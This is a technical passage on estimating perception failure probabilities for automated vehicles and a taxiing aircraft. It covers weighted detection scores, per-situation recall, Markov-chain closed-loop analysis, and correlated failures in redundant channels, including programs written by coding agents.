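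A better justification for a weighted score would be evidence that it predicts collisions. In *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*, Schreier, Renz and colleagues (2023) reviewed the driving-specific scores then available and found no numerical evidence that any tracked driving results better than mean average precision. They installed 16 versions of lidar detectors in the same simulated car and counted its collisions. The correlation with collisions was 0.903 for plain average precision and 0.955 when nearer objects counted more. With only 16 detectors, the 95% interval around 0.903 runs from about 0.74 to 0.97, so the improvement is suggestive at best. The car also used the same planner in every test, and another planner might respond to different errors.

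Liao and colleagues report a larger difference, using a score that measures whether each box covers the whole object as seen from the car and places no visible part of it too far away. In simulation, the combined score had a correlation of 0.925 with the collision rate, compared with 0.699 for mAP. They then trained a driving system to fit the near side of each object more closely. The share of planned paths that led to a collision fell from 0.111% to 0.078%, although the standard detection score also fell, from 52.4% to 51.5%.

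This is the best evidence that the choice of errors affects safety, but it does not let an engineer convert a score into a failure rate. The correlation between average precision and collisions differs considerably between the two studies, so an engineer cannot apply either figure to another car. Weighted scores help engineers choose between detectors and find their worst misses, but they do not provide the probabilities used in a fault tree.

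### Adding up error rates cell by cell

Dong and colleagues estimate such a probability for classifiers with their region-by-region method. If the regions are small cells, the calculation is:

P(error) = Σ fᵢ × eᵢ

Here fᵢ is the probability that an input falls in cell i, taken from the operational profile, and eᵢ is the classifier's error rate in that cell, measured by testing.

Their simplest example is a challenge set by Siemens Mobility, in which a classifier assigns points in a square to one of two classes, which might stand for red and green traffic lights. The calculation takes four steps:

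1. They find the smallest distance between points of different classes and make the cells slightly smaller, so that each cell should contain only one class. This gives 250 × 250 = 62,500 cells.
2. They estimate how often inputs fall in each cell by smoothing the distribution of the points already collected.
3. They run the classifier on random points in each cell and count the errors.
4. They multiply the two estimates for each cell and add the products.

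The result is an error probability of 0.49%. A plain average over the cells gives 0.30% because it does not account for how often inputs fall in each cell. Most errors occur near the border between the classes, where most inputs also fall.

The estimate may be unreliable even in two dimensions. The classifier's error rate on ordinary test data was 1.8%, almost four times the estimate. If the test points followed the operational profile, the two figures should be close. Part of the gap may come from cells that contain no data. Dong and colleagues label these cells by a majority vote of the classifier's own predictions, so they count a cell as correct even if the classifier is consistently wrong there.

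The published upper limit, 0.4899%, also looks too low. It follows from their formula only if the figure they list as the variance is the standard deviation. If the figure is a variance, the limit is about 0.88%.

The estimate is much weaker for images, because there are too many cells to test even after compression. Dong and colleagues therefore test small neighbourhoods around a random selection of the images they already have. This measures errors close to known images but not errors on the inputs between them.

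The method for images also requires stronger assumptions. The collected images have to represent actual use, but developers often balance training data so that rare classes appear as often as common ones. The final margin of error includes the uncertainty from sampling neighbourhoods but omits the uncertainty in each neighbourhood's frequency and error rate. On handwritten digits, a few neighbourhoods had so much weight that the estimated variance was unstable and the upper limit stayed loose. Dong and colleagues list most of these difficulties themselves and expect them to be easier to overcome for cars, which have far more operating data. In 2025 Zhao, one of the team, still described it as an open research question how to get rigorously from such estimates to claims about a whole system.

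### Subjective logic and the CUBICS method

*CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, August 2026) uses much larger cells that people can name, such as rain at night. A few dozen of these can cover a simple description of the operational design domain, and human annotators can supply the correct labels. However, each cell mixes easy and hard images.

CUBICS uses subjective logic, a way of reasoning about probabilities that keeps track of how much evidence supports them. An opinion about a claim consists of belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1. If a detector has found r people and missed s, the opinion that it will find the next one is:

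- belief = r / (r + s + 2)
- disbelief = s / (r + s + 2)
- uncertainty = 2 / (r + s + 2)

With no data, uncertainty is 1. It shrinks with each observation, hit or miss. To get a single estimate, the engineer divides the uncertainty between the two outcomes according to a starting assumption, normally half each, and adds the share for hits to the belief.

Fraunhofer IKS's *Metrics as an indicator of AI safety* applies this to a traffic-sign classifier that recognised 470 construction signs and missed 10, a measured recall of 98%. A cautious estimate that allows for the small sample is 96%, or about 95% if it also allows for how well the classifier's confidence matches its accuracy.

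Herd and colleagues first checked CUBICS in a simulation with eight combinations of rain, wind and time of day. Over 5,000 cycles, its estimates approached the failure rates built into the simulation, and remained least certain for rare combinations. This confirms that the arithmetic works when its assumptions hold.

The more informative test used BDD100K, a collection of 100,000 labelled road images. Herd and colleagues trained a detector called YOLOv12 on it and sorted the results for people by weather and time of day:

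| Situation | Found | Missed | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty | Estimated recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All situations pooled | 16,101 | 8,549 | 0.6531 | 0.3468 | 0.0001 | 0.653 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 0.6499 | 0.3497 | 0.0005 | 0.650 |
| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 0.5782 | 0.4164 | 0.0053 | 0.581 |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 0.2083 | 0.7083 | 0.0833 | 0.250 |

The pooled recall of 0.653 looks precise because it comes from 24,650 people. Only 22 of them appeared in fog at dawn or dusk, so the recall of 0.25 in that situation has almost no effect on the total. Its 95% interval runs from about 0.10 to 0.44, and even the top of that range is far below the daytime figure. Herd and colleagues use this situation as an example of recall that appears adequate but needs more testing, though 0.25 does not seem adequate. The data are enough to show a weakness but not to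 measure it well, and if several of the 22 people came from the same image, the evidence is weaker than the count suggests.

Herd and colleagues then combined the situations into one overall opinion, weighting each by how often it occurred. The estimated recall was again 0.653, but the uncertainty rose by a factor of about 21, from 0.000081 to 0.00174. Part of the increase comes from situations with little data, and the rest from not knowing exactly how often each situation occurs. For bicycles, cars and trucks, the uncertainty rose by a factor of between 15 and 25.

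The effect is smaller than the factor of 21 makes it sound. By the formula above, the combined opinion is as uncertain as one based on about 1,150 people instead of 24,650, and the 95% interval around the recall widens from ±0.6 percentage points to about ±2.8.

The two recall figures match because the weights come from the same images as the error counts. A real fleet may have a different profile. If 5% of the people the fleet encountered appeared in fog at dawn or dusk, overall recall would fall only to about 0.63, but that situation would account for a tenth of the misses, compared with 0.2% in the data set.

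### What can distort the estimates

The starting assumption matters when there is little data. Changing it from pessimistic to optimistic moves the recall in fog at dawn or dusk from 0.217 to 0.283, while the clear-day figure barely changes. The data included one truck in fog at night, which the detector missed, so plain recall would be 0%. CUBICS gives an estimate of 0.33 with an uncertainty of 0.67, so more data is clearly needed.

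When it is uncertain which situation a car is in, CUBICS splits each observation between the possible situations according to their estimated probabilities. If the car estimates an 80% chance that it is raining, a miss adds 0.8 to the count for rain and 0.2 to the count for dry weather.

Wrong labels are more harmful. Herd and colleagues mislabelled some of the clear-day results as coming from other situations and found that the estimates for those situations became too optimistic, especially where data were scarce. They conclude that this does not lead to overconfidence, which seems inconsistent with their formulas. Under those formulas, mislabelling just 1% of the clear-day results as fog at dawn or dusk would raise the estimated recall for that situation from 0.25 to 0.51 and cut the uncertainty from 0.083 to 0.030.

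The general method also treats weather and time of day as independent, so it gives too little weight to conditions that tend to occur together, such as fog and dawn.

Herd and colleagues acknowledge several further limits. CUBICS never discounts old observations, even if the detector's performance has changed. The overall figure leaves out situations that nobody defined, and the number of cells grows quickly as engineers add factors. Failures may cluster within a cell, for instance among people in dark clothing at night. Every miss counts equally, whether the person is close and fully visible or far away and mostly hidden, so a recall of 0.653 doesn't mean that a car would fail to detect a third of the people it needs to brake for.

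### Measuring the error that causes the hazard

Severity weights and per-situation rates complement each other, and an engineer can combine them without inventing a score. The first step is to define the error by its consequence. *Check Your Blind Spots* (2026) does this in a simulation of 155 routes by counting the times a car needed to brake and did not, and the times it braked hard unnecessarily. For the taxi in the fault-tree example, the error would be the camera failing to report a pedestrian who steps out, or reporting them too late for braking to prevent a collision. The budget for this error was 0.28% of the occasions on which a pedestrian steps out.

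The engineer then measures this error in each situation and weights the results by exposure. The figures below are invented:

| Situation | Share of occasions in service | Occasions tested | Missed | Miss rate | Share × miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 70% | 20,000 | 20 | 0.1% | 0.070% |
| Dry night | 27% | 5,000 | 15 | 0.3% | 0.081% |
| Rainy night | 3% | 200 | 4 | 2.0% | 0.060% |
| Total | 100% | 25,200 | 39 | | 0.211% |

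Pooling the tests gives 39 / 25,200 = 0.15%, which is too low because rainy nights make up 3% of the occasions in service but only 0.8% of the tests. The weighted figure of 0.21% is still within the budget.

The last step is to include the uncertainty. With 4 misses in 200 occasions, the true miss rate on rainy nights could be as high as 4.5% at 95% confidence. That would raise the total to 0.287%, just over the budget, even without allowing for uncertainty in the other two rows. Rainy nights are therefore where to test next. If 600 more tests there gave the same 2% miss rate, the upper limit would fall to about 3% and the total to 0.24%.

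To calculate expected harm, an engineer can multiply each row by the average number of deaths or injuries per miss. The calculation then includes severity only once, as a figure with a unit, and anyone who disagrees with that figure can replace it.

Herd and colleagues propose giving each component a contract that states what it guarantees and under what assumptions. A detector's guarantee could then support the assumptions of the planner that uses it. They tested CUBICS on a single detector and left combining contracts across components to future work. A planner's contract would need more than the miss rate in each situation, because a planner that can tolerate one missed frame may not tolerate ten in a row.

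## Combining error rates when perception and control interact over time

The "No Entry" sign stayed where it was whatever the network reported, so one formula could cover all twelve images of it. In steering, each report affects the next camera image. If a network wrongly reports that a taxiing aircraft is pointing left, the controller steers right, and the next image is taken from an aircraft that really is pointing right. The network's error rate may be far higher on that image than on the first, so multiplying its average error rate by itself can give the wrong probability of two errors in a row.

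### From a confusion matrix to a Markov chain

Engineers can follow this feedback with a Markov chain, a model that lists the states a system can be in and gives the probability of moving from each state to each other state in one time step. The calculation has four steps:

1. Divide the vehicle's possible situations into a small number of states, such as "centred" and "turned left", and mark the unsafe ones.
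2. Run the detector on labelled test images from each state, and turn the counts in the confusion matrix into the probability of each reading in that state.
3. For each reading, find the action the controller would take and the state that action would lead to.
4. Add up the probabilities of all readings that lead to the same next state, then calculate the chance of reaching an unsafe state within a given number of time steps.

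As a formula, the probability of moving from state s to state s′ is:

P(s → s′) = Σ P(y | s), over every reading y that makes the controller move the vehicle from s to s′

*Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray, 2021) demonstrates its method with a car that approaches a pedestrian, another object or an empty pavement. The car must stop beside the pavement if a pedestrian is there, and must not stop there otherwise. At every step, the controller acts on the classifier's latest output. It slows the car for a pedestrian or an object, stops it only for a pedestrian, and speeds it up if the pavement seems empty. A misreading therefore matters only if it changes the action. The car's speed, measured in road cells per step, can change by at most one at each step.

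When a pedestrian is present, the classifier reports a pedestrian with probability 10/15, an object with probability 2/15 and an empty pavement with probability 3/15. If the car's top speed is one cell per step, only the last report before the stopping point matters, and the car stops 67% of the time. A car that starts at ten cells per step, 55 cells from the stopping point, has to slow down at all ten steps. In the first nine, it slows down whether the classifier reports a pedestrian or an object, so with the same confusion matrix its chance of stopping is (12/15)⁹ × 10/15, or about 9%. (The paper prints this result ten times too high.)

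Badithela and colleagues also varied the classifier's precision and recall for pedestrians. Higher recall with lower precision made the car more likely to stop for a pedestrian, but also more likely to stop when no pedestrian was there. They conclude that a developer cannot satisfy all the system's requirements by maximising either score.

### The TaxiNet aircraft study

*Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) applies the method to an experimental Boeing system that keeps an aircraft on the centre line of a taxiway. A neural network called TaxiNet estimates from each camera image how far the aircraft is from the line and which way it is pointing. A controller then steers left, right or straight ahead.

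There are two safety requirements: the aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the line and within 35 degrees of its direction. The researchers divided these ranges into five bands of position and three of heading, which gives 15 safe states. They then ran TaxiNet on 11,108 images from Boeing. The results for heading were:

| True heading | Read as straight | Read as left | Read as right | Images |
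|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 4,748 (67.5%) | 2,139 (30.4%) | 148 (2.1%) | 7,035 |
| Left | 91 (4.3%) | 2,010 (95.7%) | 0 | 2,101 |
| Right | 744 (37.7%) | 211 (10.7%) | 1,017 (51.6%) | 1,972 |

Overall, TaxiNet put 70% of the images in the correct heading band and 62% in the correct position band.

Păsăreanu and colleagues also tested a simple run-time monitor that checks the network's internal values for patterns that had accompanied large errors on a separate set of 5,554 images. If an image fails the check, the system takes another, and it aborts after ten failures in a row. Of the 11,108 images, 9,125 (82.1%) passed. Among those, accuracy rose to 76% for heading and 66% for position.

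A model-checking program called PRISM can calculate the chance of breaking a requirement over a horizon of 30 in less than a tenth of a second. The paper presents its results only as graphs, but it includes the model's code, and three control steps are few enough to work out by hand. For an aircraft that starts on the line and pointing straight, the published probabilities give:

| Event within three control steps | Without the check | With the check |
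|---|---|---|
| More than 8 metres from the line | 0.91% | 0.40% |
| Turned more than 35 degrees | 1.7% | 0.76% |

The check more than halves both risks, although it improves heading accuracy by only six percentage points.

Without the check, more than 99% of each risk comes from aircraft that have turned right. TaxiNet classifies 30% of straight headings as left, so the controller steers right, into the heading that TaxiNet classifies least accurately. Images of right-hand headings make up only 18% of the test set, so the overall accuracy barely reflects the problem.

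The benefit of the check depends on the optimistic assumption that repeated images pass or fail independently. The model gives every new image an 82.1% chance of passing, so ten failures in a row have a probability of 0.179¹⁰, or about 3 in 100 million. But if dirt on the lens made the first image fail, it would probably make the next nine fail too. The model also keeps the aircraft in the same state while the camera tries again, whereas a real aircraft would keep rolling.

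The researchers used a second program, FACT, to calculate confidence intervals that account for the limited number of test images. The intervals were narrower with the check than without it. However, FACT could not analyze more than three steps within two hours. Even to reach three steps, the researchers had to leave out misreadings that never occurred in the data. For example, TaxiNet never read a left heading as right in 2,101 images, so the rate is probably below 0.14%, but not necessarily zero. When they included such misreadings over fewer steps, the interval hardly changed.

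### A three-state example

A much simpler chain shows how the calculation works over a longer period. The aircraft is centred, turned or out of limits, and the network reports either "centred" or "turned":

- When the aircraft is centred, the network misreads it with probability 0.325, and the controller turns it unnecessarily. Otherwise it stays centred.
- When the aircraft is turned, the network misreads it with probability 0.043, and the aircraft goes out of limits. Otherwise the controller straightens it.
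- An aircraft that goes out of limits stays there.

This example simplifies TaxiNet. Its two rates come from TaxiNet's results for straight and left headings, but it ignores the aircraft's position, treats right turns like left ones, and assumes that a single uncorrected turn takes the aircraft out of limits.

After one step, the aircraft is centred with probability 0.675 and turned with probability 0.325. The chance that it is centred after two steps is 0.675 × 0.675 + 0.325 × 0.957 = 0.767, and the chance that it is out of limits is 0.325 × 0.043 = 0.014. Repeating the calculation gives:

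| Steps | Centred | Turned | Out of limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67.5% | 32.5% | 0% |
| 2 | 76.7% | 21.9% | 1.4% |
| 3 | 72.7% | 24.9% | 2.3% |
| 30 | 55.1% | 18.1% | 26.8% |

Treating the 29 pairs of successive steps as independent overestimates the risk, because the dangerous sequence can start only when the aircraft is centred, and the aircraft is turned about a quarter of the time. With an independent 1.4% chance per pair of taking the aircraft out of limits, the total chance would be about 34%.

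A developer can also use the chain to decide which error to reduce. The table below gives accuracy on the 9,136 test images with a straight or left heading.

| Change | Accuracy | Out of limits within 30 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.0% | 26.8% |
| Halve the misreading rate when centred | 86.5% | 16.2% |
| Halve the misreading rate when turned | 74.5% | 14.4% |
| Halve both | 87.0% | 8.4% |

Halving the error rate when turned improves accuracy by only half a percentage point, but it improves safety slightly more than halving the error rate when centred does. A team choosing between the two resulting networks by accuracy would therefore pick the less safe one.

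### Errors that persist between images

All these calculations assume that errors are independent from image to image, as Păsăreanu and colleagues state. The assumption can fail here, as it did with the snow-covered sign. For example, a shadow across the taxiway could mislead the network for several seconds.

An engineer can add persistence to the chain by including the previous reading in each state. For TaxiNet, 15 true states and 15 possible previous readings make 225 combinations, each with 15 possible next readings. The model would need 3,375 probabilities, and 11,108 images would provide only about three for each. The images would also have to be sequences from real taxiing rather than separate pictures.

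Another option is to put an upper bound on the errors over a whole journey, without modelling how one error leads to the next. In *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems*, Waite, Geng and colleagues (2025) record the largest error in each of many test journeys and sort these values. If a new journey comes from the same conditions, its largest error has a 95% chance of being below a value near the cutoff for the top 5% of the list. This holds however closely the errors within a journey are related, because each journey counts as a single observation. They then calculate everywhere the vehicle could go if its errors stayed below that value.

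A single limit is too pessimistic if the network is accurate in most places and poor in a few. Waite and colleagues therefore divide the possible states into regions with separate limits, and make each limit stricter so that they all hold together with 95% probability. They tested this on a simulated car that has to build up speed to climb a hill, using 4,000 journeys with blurred images. With seven regions, the largest set of places the car could be had a size of 0.115, compared with 0.225 for an earlier method that sets a limit for each time step. The calculation took about five times as long.

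This approach works better for guarantees of 95% or 99% than for guarantees of a very small failure probability. A 99.999% guarantee requires at least 99,999 test journeys with one region and about 700,000 with seven. The journeys must use the same controller as the final system, since a different controller would take the vehicle to different places.

### Changing conditions

A confusion matrix averages over the conditions in its test images. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (Watson, Alur and colleagues, 2025) divided the TaxiNet images into bright and dark sets. Heading accuracy was 91.25% on the bright set and 53.87% on the dark set.

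They built a separate Markov chain for each kind of light and ran each for 20 steps. For each starting state, the result is the chance of an error during those steps and the probability of ending in each safe state. Results for successive periods can then be joined, because the end of one is the start of the next. The researchers calculated the highest chance of breaking either safety requirement, given at least a 90% chance that the aircraft starts centred and straight:

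| First 20 steps | Next 20 steps | Highest chance of an error |
|---|---|---|
| Bright | Bright | 3.0% |
| Bright | Dark | 32.3% |
| Dark | Bright | 36.8% |
| Dark | Dark | 55.1% |
| Pooled | Pooled | 30.7% |

The pooled model uses one confusion matrix for all the images, as if the light changed at random at every step. Its figure of 30.7% is about ten times the 3.0% for bright conditions and little more than half the 55.1% for dark ones. If 90% of journeys at an airport took place entirely in bright light and the rest entirely in the dark, the risk would be at most 0.9 × 3.0% + 0.1 × 55.1%, or about 8%.

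Watson and colleagues also derive an upper limit for cases where nobody knows the order of conditions in advance. For suitable starting conditions, the chance of an error over k periods of bright or dark is at most 1 − (1 − 0.306)ᵏ. This limit exceeds 80% by the fifth period, so it has little practical use for TaxiNet. In a second study, which simulated a model racing car, the highest chance of failure was 6.9% on a loop of four right turns and 33.8% on a loop of four left turns. The researchers advise caution about the exact values because their models are highly simplified, but a developer can still use such large differences to decide where to look for problems.

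Splitting the data only works for conditions that somebody has identified. In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) offer a test for a new environment. They build a chain with a range for each probability instead of a single value. They then collect data in the new environment and estimate the probability that the true error rates there fall within those ranges. They call this probability the conformance confidence.

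In the main experiment, a simulated agent moved towards a target whose position it could estimate only roughly. Conformance confidence was 0.65 to 0.78 for four data sets from the original environment, and 0 in ten environments with a constant bias in the estimates. The agent reached the target in every run in the original environment, but in at most 50.5% of runs in the biased ones.

The separation is perfect, but the test was easy because the researchers left out environments with smaller biases, which they could not classify conclusively. Those are the environments where an engineer would most need help. The researchers also use the median confidence over all the states, which would hardly change if the detector became useless in a few of them. For an aircraft like the one in the TaxiNet study, a few states on the right could account for nearly all the risk.

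### States that are too coarse

The TaxiNet model divides position into bands 3.2 metres wide and gives the network the same error rates throughout each band. A detector's performance can change considerably over that distance. *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues, 2025) accounts for this by widening the range of each probability in two stages. The first allows for the limited number of test images, and the second allows for changes in performance within a single state, such as a position band.

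One simulated detector finds an obstacle 62% of the time at 30 metres and 38% of the time at 40 metres. Suppose a single state covers all distances from 30 to 40 metres, and the detector finds the obstacle in 100 of 200 test images. The 95% interval for the average detection rate is 0.43 to 0.57. The detection rate differs by 0.245 between the two ends of the state, and extending the interval by that amount in both directions gives 0.18 to 0.82. The model checker then uses the values in this wider interval that are worst for safety.

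Cleaveland and colleagues tested the method on automatic emergency braking in the CARLA simulator, using the YOLO11 detector and a parked car as the obstacle. To build the model, they collected 181,000 detection results at a steady 6 metres per second. To find the true risk, they ran 500 trials in which the braking car approached the obstacle at 20 metres per second from 50 metres away. It crashed in 330 of them, so its chance of stopping safely was between about 30% and 38%.

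The range from the full method contained the true value for every state width tested. Without the second stage of widening, the range contained it only for narrow states. A later version of Badithela and colleagues' method, which lets the confusion matrix vary with distance but uses single estimates, never did. This is good evidence that uncertainty in the error rates can change the conclusion, and that ignoring it can lead an engineer to trust a precise but wrong result.

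The guarantee depends on correctly estimating how much performance changes within a state. Cleaveland and colleagues estimate this by fitting a smooth curve to the whole data set, so they could miss a sudden drop at one distance, for example where a reflection hides the obstacle. Narrower states reduce this problem but contain fewer images each, which widens the first part of the range.

The width of the states can affect the result more than the system does. Peper and colleagues varied it in their target-reaching experiment while keeping the same agent:

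| Width of each state | Guaranteed chance of success | Conformance confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 3.6% | 0.464 |
| 0.8 | 6.7% | 0.450 |
| 0.75 | 69.5% | 0.314 |
| 0.5 | 99.98% | 0.406 |

A guarantee of 3.6% means that the model is too coarse to rule out failure, not that the agent usually fails. The last row is also uncertain, because the paper elsewhere gives about 69% for a width of 0.5 and does not explain the difference. An assessor should therefore ask for results at several widths and be wary of a guarantee that appears at only one.

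### Injecting errors into a simulator

An engineer can avoid dividing the world into states by running the real planner and controller in a simulator and replacing only the detector with a perception error model. The model takes the true positions of objects from the simulator and returns what a detector might output, including misses, false detections and wrong positions. The simulator doesn't need to produce realistic images, and the engineer can change the error rates without training a new network.

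Such a model can include errors that last across several images. Suppose a detector runs ten times a second and misses a pedestrian in 10% of images. If its errors are independent, only about one in a billion runs of misses lasts ten images (one second) or more. Another detector with about the same miss rate could have a 2.2% chance of missing after a hit and an 80% chance of missing after a miss. About 13% of its runs of misses would then last at least ten images. Running the planner with both detectors would show whether it can tolerate long runs of misses as well as short ones.

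The main drawback of simulation is the number of runs it needs. To show with 95% confidence that a car fails on fewer than one in 100,000 occasions, an engineer needs about 300,000 simulated occasions without a failure, whereas a Markov chain gives the probability in a single calculation. Even for a very common failure, the 500 braking runs in CARLA left a range of eight percentage points in the estimated probability. The simulated errors also have to resemble the real detector's errors, so simulation needs the same kind of data as the chain, including how long errors last.

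A Markov chain suits early design work on systems with a simple controller and a few well-defined states, such as taxiing along a line. Engineers can use it to compare dozens of possible detectors in minutes and identify the misreadings that matter most. If the result will support a safety claim, they should replace the single probabilities with ranges and build a separate chain for each important condition. Limits on whole journeys suit a fixed controller whose vehicle has well-understood motion, particularly if errors tend to persist.

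Error injection is the better choice in traffic, where the planner's decisions depend on earlier images and other road users react to the car. An engineer who can use both methods should first give the simulator the same independent errors that the chain assumes. If the results differ, the states are probably too coarse or the model of the controller is wrong. If they agree, adding persistent errors to the simulator will show how much the chain's result depends on assuming that errors are independent.

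## Estimating what redundant channels and monitors add

In the fault tree for the automated taxi, the camera and the lidar could each miss about 0.28% of the pedestrians who step out, because independent misses at that rate coincide on only 8 occasions in a million. By the same reasoning, two channels that each fail once in 1,000 demands fail together once in a million. Both calculations assume independence, but whatever makes a demand hard for one channel often makes it hard for the other, so their errors tend to coincide. Errors persist across successive images for much the same reason.

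### Why some demands defeat both channels

In 1985 Eckhardt and Lee worked out the effect for programs that separate teams write to one specification. Their theory places the cause in the inputs rather than the programs, as Rovai notes in *Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent* (2026): some inputs are hard for everyone. Let θ(x), the difficulty of demand x, be the probability that a channel fails on x. For a frozen network, θ(x) is best understood as the share of all the networks a development process might have produced that would fail on x. For two channels from the same process:

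P(both fail) = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

Suppose each channel fails with probability 0.1 on the same 1% of demands and never fails on the rest. Each channel then fails on 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001 of demands, as before, but both fail on 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001 of them. The square of the average failure probability contributes one-hundredth of this figure, and the variance in failure probability across demands contributes the rest. Once the first channel has failed, the demand must be one of the 1%, so the second fails with probability 0.1 instead of 0.001.

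Many experiments report a correlation coefficient, ρ, between the errors of two channels. If both fail with probability p, they fail together with probability p² + ρp(1 − p). In the example, ρ is about 0.1, which most researchers would call weak, yet it makes joint failure a hundred times as likely as it would be if the channels failed independently. To keep joint failure less than twice as likely as under independence, ρ would have to be below about 0.001.

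A variance cannot be negative, so under this model two channels from one process do no better than independence on average. Littlewood and Miller showed in 1989 that channels from deliberately different processes can. Each process has its own difficulty function, and the covariance between the two functions replaces the variance:

P(both fail) = (average of θ for A) × (average of θ for B) + covariance

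The covariance is negative if the demands that are hard for one channel are easy for the other. For example, half of all demands might occur in bad weather and half among metal clutter. If a camera fails on 0.19% of the first half and 0.01% of the second, and a radar has the reverse rates, each fails once in 1,000 demands overall, but they fail together only about once in five million. A small share of demands that are hard for both channels can remove this advantage. If one demand in 1,000 combines bad weather with clutter, and each channel fails on such demands with probability 0.1, those demands alone add one joint failure per 100,000 demands overall.

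Engineers can estimate part of the dependence from the miss rates they already have for each situation. The table below uses the taxi camera's rates from the earlier example and adds invented ones for the lidar.

| Situation | Share of occasions | Camera misses | Lidar misses | Both miss, per million occasions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 70% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.7 |
| Dry night | 27% | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.8 |
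| Rainy night | 3% | 2.0% | 4.0% | 24.0 |
| All | 100% | 0.211% | 0.217% | 25.5 |

Each sensor meets its budget of 0.28%, and multiplying their overall rates gives 4.6 joint misses per million, below the 8 allowed. Multiplying their rates within each situation and then adding the results gives 25.5 per million, more than three times the allowed number. The true figure is probably higher, because the calculation treats the sensors as independent within each situation, even though conditions also vary from one rainy night to another.

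### Programs written by people and by coding agents

Knight and Leveson tested the independence assumption in 1986. They asked 27 programmers at two universities to write the same missile-interception program without communicating. Each program had to pass 200 acceptance tests and then ran on a million random inputs. Programs failed together significantly more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and later analysis traced most of the joint failures to a few kinds of geometry mistakes.

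*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. It used the original specification, five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed the acceptance tests, and 27 of those made no errors on a million inputs. At least two programs failed on 429 of the inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the programs had failed independently. Many agents had made the same mistake. To find the smallest circle around three points, they calculated the circle that passes through all three, which can be larger.

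Voting still reduced errors. For every possible group of three programs, Ron and colleagues counted the inputs on which at least two were wrong. The average was 131, compared with 387 for a single program. They call this the strongest evidence so far that the approach is useful with coding agents.

The average overstates the benefit of voting, though, because more than four-fifths of the improvement comes from outvoting one program that failed on 10,469 inputs. The published totals fit exactly if 18 of the 48 programs fail on the same 419 inputs. A randomly chosen program then has a 37.5% chance of containing that fault, and a group of three has a 31% chance of including at least two programs with it, in which case the vote fails. Voting therefore removed the errors peculiar to individual programs but left most of the failures caused by the shared fault.

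The gains were also modest in a broader study, *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026). It covers 224 programming problems, twelve models, five languages and three ways of prompting. On ordinary inputs, about 66% of program pairs failed together significantly more often than chance would explain, and on edge cases about 72% did. Majority votes among three programs raised the share of fully correct results from 0.88 to 0.90, and votes among five raised it to 0.91. These gains were 43% and 44%, respectively, of those expected if the programs failed independently.

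The choice of model mattered most. Groups of three programs from a single model achieved 27% of the expected gain, while changing the prompt made almost no difference. The strongest pair of models reached a reliability of 0.97, but one of its members reached 0.98 alone. Nogueira and colleagues did not test the largest frontier models, so their figures may not apply to the best current models. They also assumed in their baseline that all tests within a category are equally hard, so some of the dependence they measured comes from the varying difficulty that Eckhardt and Lee described. Dependence from this source harms a redundant system as much as dependence from any other.

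### Several object detectors watching one scene

Errors in learned perception follow a similar pattern. Li, Sarna and Lin (2025), in *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models*, trained several kinds of model on the same small set of everyday images. The errors of two convolutional networks of different sizes were strongly correlated with each other but only weakly correlated with those of other kinds of model. Using a different algorithm therefore adds more diversity than using a bigger version of the same one.

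Object detection needs its own measures, because one image can contain many objects and a detector may find only some of them. Nagao and Machida (2026) propose two in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*. For each image, they list the real objects together with any false detections. Coverage is the share of this list on which at least one detector is right, and certainty is the share on which all of them are right. They then average both measures over the images. If an image contains a person whom both detectors find, a bicycle that only one finds and a dog that neither finds, coverage is 2/3 and certainty is 1/3.

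Coverage is an upper bound on what any voting rule could achieve, since no rule can recover an object that every detector missed, and certainty is a lower bound. In simulated driving, a single detector scored 0.806 on both measures. Using five different detectors on the same camera image raised coverage to 0.956 and lowered certainty to 0.628. Using one detector on images from five cameras, mounted up to 60 centimetres either side of the centre, raised coverage to only 0.903.

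These measures also make it possible to check for dependence. One minus coverage is the share on which both detectors in a pair err, and one minus certainty is the share on which at least one does. Adding these gives the sum of the two detectors' separate error rates. For a given sum, the product of the rates is largest when they are equal, so it is possible to calculate the most that independence would allow:

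| Pair of detectors | Coverage | Certainty | Both err | Most that independence allows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS and SSD | 0.929 | 0.678 | 7.1% | 3.9% |
| YOLOv8n and RT-DETR | 0.904 | 0.726 | 9.6% | 3.4% |
| YOLOv8n and YOLOv5n | 0.845 | 0.750 | 15.6% | 4.1% |

Even the most diverse of these pairs erred together almost twice as often as expected if their errors were independent, and the two YOLO detectors, which share a design, erred together nearly four times as often as expected.

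High coverage is also hard to turn into better output, because the system has no way to identify which detector is right. The best single detector had a mean average precision of 0.588. Combining five detectors gave the highest coverage, but a mean average precision between 0.410 and 0.563, depending on the voting rule. Four detectors under a majority rule did slightly better than the best single one, at 0.609. Nagao and Machida obtained all these results in one simulated town, and their measures, including mean average precision, do not weight errors by how dangerous they are.

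### Mobileye's argument for testing channels separately

Mobileye, a company that develops automated-driving systems, builds one perception channel from cameras and another from radar and lidar. In its 2017 paper *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, the company argues that testing such channels separately takes far less data than testing the combination. The paper distinguishes a safety-critical miss, in which the system judges a dangerous situation to be safe, from a safety-critical ghost, in which it judges a safe situation to be dangerous.

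The saving is easy to calculate for the two channels at the start of this section. To show directly, with 95% confidence, that they fail together at most once in a million demands, an engineer needs about 3 million demands without a joint failure. Showing that each fails at most once in 1,000 takes only about 3,700 demands without a failure of either. (The engineer needs 97.5% confidence in each result to have 95% in both.)

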